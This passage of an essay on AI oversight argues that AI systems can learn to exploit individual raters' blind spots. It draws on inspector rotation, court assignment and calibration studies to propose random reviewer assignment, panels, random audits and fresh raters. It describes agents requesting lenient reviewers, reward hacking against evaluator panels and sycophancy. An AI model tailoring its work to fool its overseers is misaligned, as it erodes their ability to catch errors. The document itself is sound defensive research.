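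That effect was small. A newcomer 65% stricter than her predecessor found only about 2% more critical violations than she would have if the restaurant had expected her. In the other two categories, the effect was absent or reversed. Yet after accounting for inspectors' tastes, newcomers still found 13% to 18% more violations than an inspector on a second visit, which Jin and Lee attribute mostly to greater attention.

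Rotating the people who review AI outputs could therefore be worthwhile even if the system isn't tailoring anything to them. Tailoring may also be a bigger problem with AI than it was in Florida, because an inspector visited the same restaurant only three or four times on average, whereas one reviewer may give an assistant thousands of verdicts.

Jin and Lee also simulated assigning inspectors at random within each district. In the simulation, first-time visits rose from 27% of inspections to more than 80%, and inspectors detected 11% to 18% more violations, depending on the category. They note that more rotation would require more travel and therefore more staff. For people who review AI, the main drawback would be lost familiarity, because someone who has worked on a program for years may spot an error that a newcomer can't. The patent office faces the same trade-off with specialised examiners.

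Exceptions can undo random assignment, as they did in Waco, where related cases kept going to Judge Albright. If an assistant's revised work always returns to the person who rejected the first version, each round gives the assistant more information about that person. A project could let the usual reviewer handle the revisions and have a different, randomly chosen person give the final approval.

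An assistant should also have no say in who reviews its work. A coding agent that can request a particular reviewer is in much the same position as a plaintiff who files in Amarillo, and training could teach it to request the most lenient reviewer.

Developers have a similar choice when they hire people to evaluate their systems. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues) examines the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. The auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although the true figures were usually higher. A two-year experiment gave auditors an incentive to be accurate. They reported more truthfully, and the factories reduced their pollution. Randomly assigning raters would offer little protection if their next contract depended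 on pleasing the developer.

### Panels

A panel makes it harder to win approval by exploiting one person's weakness. Suppose an assistant's usual reviewer misses 90% of its errors because they tend to fall where that reviewer is weak, while two colleagues would each miss only 20%. If the three vote independently, a majority vote lets through 33% of the errors, and requiring all three to approve lets through 4%. The stricter rule also rejects more good work. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 10% of sound outputs, it would reject 27% of them.

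Panels don't help if their members share a weakness, and a majority vote can increase its effect. If three raters each independently choose the flattering answer 75% of the time, the panel will choose it 84% of the time.

Model judges share many of their errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were related, and counted a verdict as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 people. Kohli then estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth, using a formula from survey statistics:

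n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

A panel of k judges counts as k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) independent votes, where φ is the average correlation between the judges' errors. Nine judges count as nine votes if φ is 0 and as one vote if φ is 1. Kohli measured a φ of 0.391, so the nine judges counted as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation would never raise the total above about 2.6.

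The panel of nine models was 72.0% accurate, and its best member was 71.8% accurate. Judges with the same individual error rates but independent errors would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Cleverer ways of combining the votes barely helped, and the three most similar pairs of models came from different companies. Human panels did better, and Kohli estimates that ten people were equivalent to between four and six independent votes on the same kind of task.

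Kohli's models are no longer the most capable, but using more capable ones as judges may not solve the problem. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) finds that stronger model judges are less biased but still show some bias, and that mixing model families does not make their errors independent.

A system that trains against a panel can learn what the panel's members have in common. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found that groups of reward models were harder to exploit than single ones, especially if their members had differed since the earliest stage of training. The groups could still be exploited where all their members made similar errors. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a model that trained on maths problems against several evaluators. Its accuracy improved at first, then fell while the evaluators' scores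 kept rising.

Human panels are expensive. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025) used three expert annotators for each item and paid experts $250 an hour. A developer on a limited budget would probably gain more from two reviewers with different training and tools than from five with the same background.

### Written reasons and a second reviewer

Judges give reasons partly so that a higher court can see where they went wrong. Some projects also ask raters for reasons. *OSReward* (2026) collected verdicts on AI agents that operate computers. Three people independently judged each recording and wrote down their reasons, and more experienced researchers settled disagreements. The work took about 800 hours. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) had raters commit to a judgement and an explanation before they saw an AI-generated comparison of the two answers they were judging. They could then revise their judgement,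 so the comparison could help them catch something they had missed without influencing their first verdict.

Neither project tested whether these steps protect raters from a system that adapts to them. Writing reasons should make snap judgements less likely, and it gives a second reviewer something to examine. But Chen and colleagues showed that reasons also reveal who wrote them, and a system can learn from them what a rater checks. A developer can keep most of the benefit by giving the reasons to auditors and leaving the reasons out of the training data.

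Appeals are harder to transfer from the courts. A losing litigant has a reason to appeal, but nobody in the review process has one when a reviewer wrongly accepts an AI system's work. In *OSReward*, senior researchers saw the cases on which the three raters disagreed, so they would usually have missed an error that fooled all three. A system that has learned which errors its reviewers miss will produce errors of this kind.

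A second reviewer therefore needs to check some accepted work at random. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) recommends this for medical AI, including cases where the judges agreed, and advises hiding the first verdict from the auditor. Suppose a reviewer accepts 1,000 outputs, 100 of them faulty, and an auditor who can recognise the faults rechecks 50 at random. The auditor has only about a one in 200 chance of finding no faults, so the audit will almost certainly reveal the problem. But it will find only about five of the 100 faults, and someone will then have to recheck the other 950 outputs.

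### Calibrating raters

Calibration means training raters to apply the same standard. In a 2016 article, Ho, a law professor at Stanford, describes a randomised trial with the food inspectors of King County, which includes Seattle. For 16 weeks, half of the inspectors spent one day a week visiting restaurants with a randomly chosen colleague. The two inspectors scored the same conditions independently, and the group then discussed the rules that had caused the most confusion.

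The paired inspectors disagreed nearly 60% of the time. The programme made inspectors more consistent with one another. It also raised the number of violations they detected by 17% to 19%, mainly because inspectors who had been reluctant to cite violations began to do so. Ho compares the programme to the sentencing councils of the 1960s, in which federal judges in Detroit, Chicago and Brooklyn met weekly to discuss their cases. A Detroit judge reported that the discussions affected about a third of sentencing decisions.

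Calibration reduces the differences between raters that tailoring exploits. If discussion moved rater A's preference for short answers from 80% to 60% and rater B's from 30% to 50%, a system that knew which of them was judging would win 55% of comparisons, the same as one that didn't. But if the raters agree on the wrong standard, calibration strengthens a shared bias, which neither anonymity nor a larger panel will remove.

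The choice of standard therefore matters a great deal. When Jin and Lee simulated making every Florida inspector as strict as the average one, detected violations fell. When they simulated making every inspector as strict as the strictest one, detections rose, and the increase was 12 to 17 times the increase from random assignment.

Some disagreement among raters comes from unclear instructions rather than differences between people. Coyne points out that raters told to make sure outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" can't tell whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own views. Clearer instructions are an easy improvement, whichever role the raters have.

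Coyne also explains that calibration is a mistake when raters are supposed to represent the public. Choosing raters because they agree with the designers, or correcting them when they disagree, removes the independence that gave their judgement its authority. Calibration is much better suited to checking for security flaws than to judging what is offensive.

### Testing on raters the system has never met

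The most direct way to detect tailoring is to show the system's work to people whose judgements never influenced its training. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* warned in 2019 that evaluating a model with the same people who had trained it was "perilous", because training encourages the model to exploit quirks of the rating process.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports an early test of this kind on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write examples and rate answers for training, then a separate group who took no part in it. The new raters preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 about as strongly as the original raters did. The researchers also divided the original raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups, leaving out a different one each time. The models predicted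 the choices of raters they had trained on with 72.4% accuracy and the choices of the group left out with 69.6% accuracy.

A gap of about three points suggests that the reward models learned mostly what raters had in common. However, the new raters came from the same contracting firms as the original raters, so the two groups may have shared many tastes. The test also provides little evidence about an assistant that works with one reviewer for a year.

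The same method works with model judges. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) used two models that had played no part in the reward to judge the results, since the score the system trained on was bound to rise. This is a weaker check than using people, because model judges share many errors.

Testing a model on new raters shows whether it has adapted to particular people, but it can't expose a weakness that the new raters share with the old ones. The people who tried OpenAI's sycophantic update before its release seemed to like it. To detect a shared weakness, a developer needs a measure of quality that doesn't depend on approval, such as outputs with known errors or more thorough tests of a program. It can then compare how many of the known errors the usual and new raters miss.

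Raters also stop being new as a developer reuses them. If a developer tests ten versions of a system on the same group and releases the version the group likes best, the group has influenced which version is released. Repeating this for every release amounts to slowly training the system on those raters, so the developer has to keep recruiting new ones.

### Who should profile the raters?

A developer needs a profile of a rater to find and correct the rater's blind spots. The institution that employs the raters is the obvious one to build it, just as a court is best placed to study its own judges. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) argues that modelling how judges decide could help make them more consistent and accurate. *PrivacyAlign* did something similar on a small scale. It reviewed raters whose work had attracted many quality warnings and removed those it confirmed to be poor,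 along with all their ratings.

Whoever decides which raters to remove can change what an AI system learns to treat as harmful. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. It also moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. They argue that many of the inconsistent answers were never real preferences. Even if they are right, a developer should record its decisions to remove raters and test how much those decisions alter the results.

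Profiles used for correction should measure a rater's errors against known answers, where these exist, rather than how much the rater differs from the average. A rater who disagrees with colleagues may be the only one noticing a real problem, just as an unusual judge may be the one deciding correctly.

Raters should be able to see their own profiles and dispute any mistakes. The people who audit the rating process also need the profiles, but the training team should not have them, because a file listing what each rater fails to notice would show how to game the ratings, and it could end up in the training data by accident. Outside auditors and the public could receive group figures, such as how often raters miss known errors, without learning who missed them.

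Managers are the hardest case because they need some information to train staff and replace careless workers. But contract raters lack a federal judge's job security, and the removal of immigration judges with high grant rates shows how an employer can use such figures. A rater who expects to lose work for disagreeing with the majority will stop reporting what the majority misses. Managers could instead receive raters' results on questions with known answers, and disregard their opinions on disputed questions when making decisions about their jobs.

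The law could support these safeguards by placing duties on developers. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act already covers human oversight. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) examines how hard it would be to prove that an overseer had relied too much on a system's output. On questions such as fairness in hiring, people disagree about what the right outcome would have been, and expert testimony seems to be the only workable proof for now. A ban on tailoring outputs to overseers would raise the same problem of proof. A duty to keep records would be easier to enforce. The records could include how the developer assigned raters, which raters it removed, what random audits found and how the system performed with people who had no part in its training.
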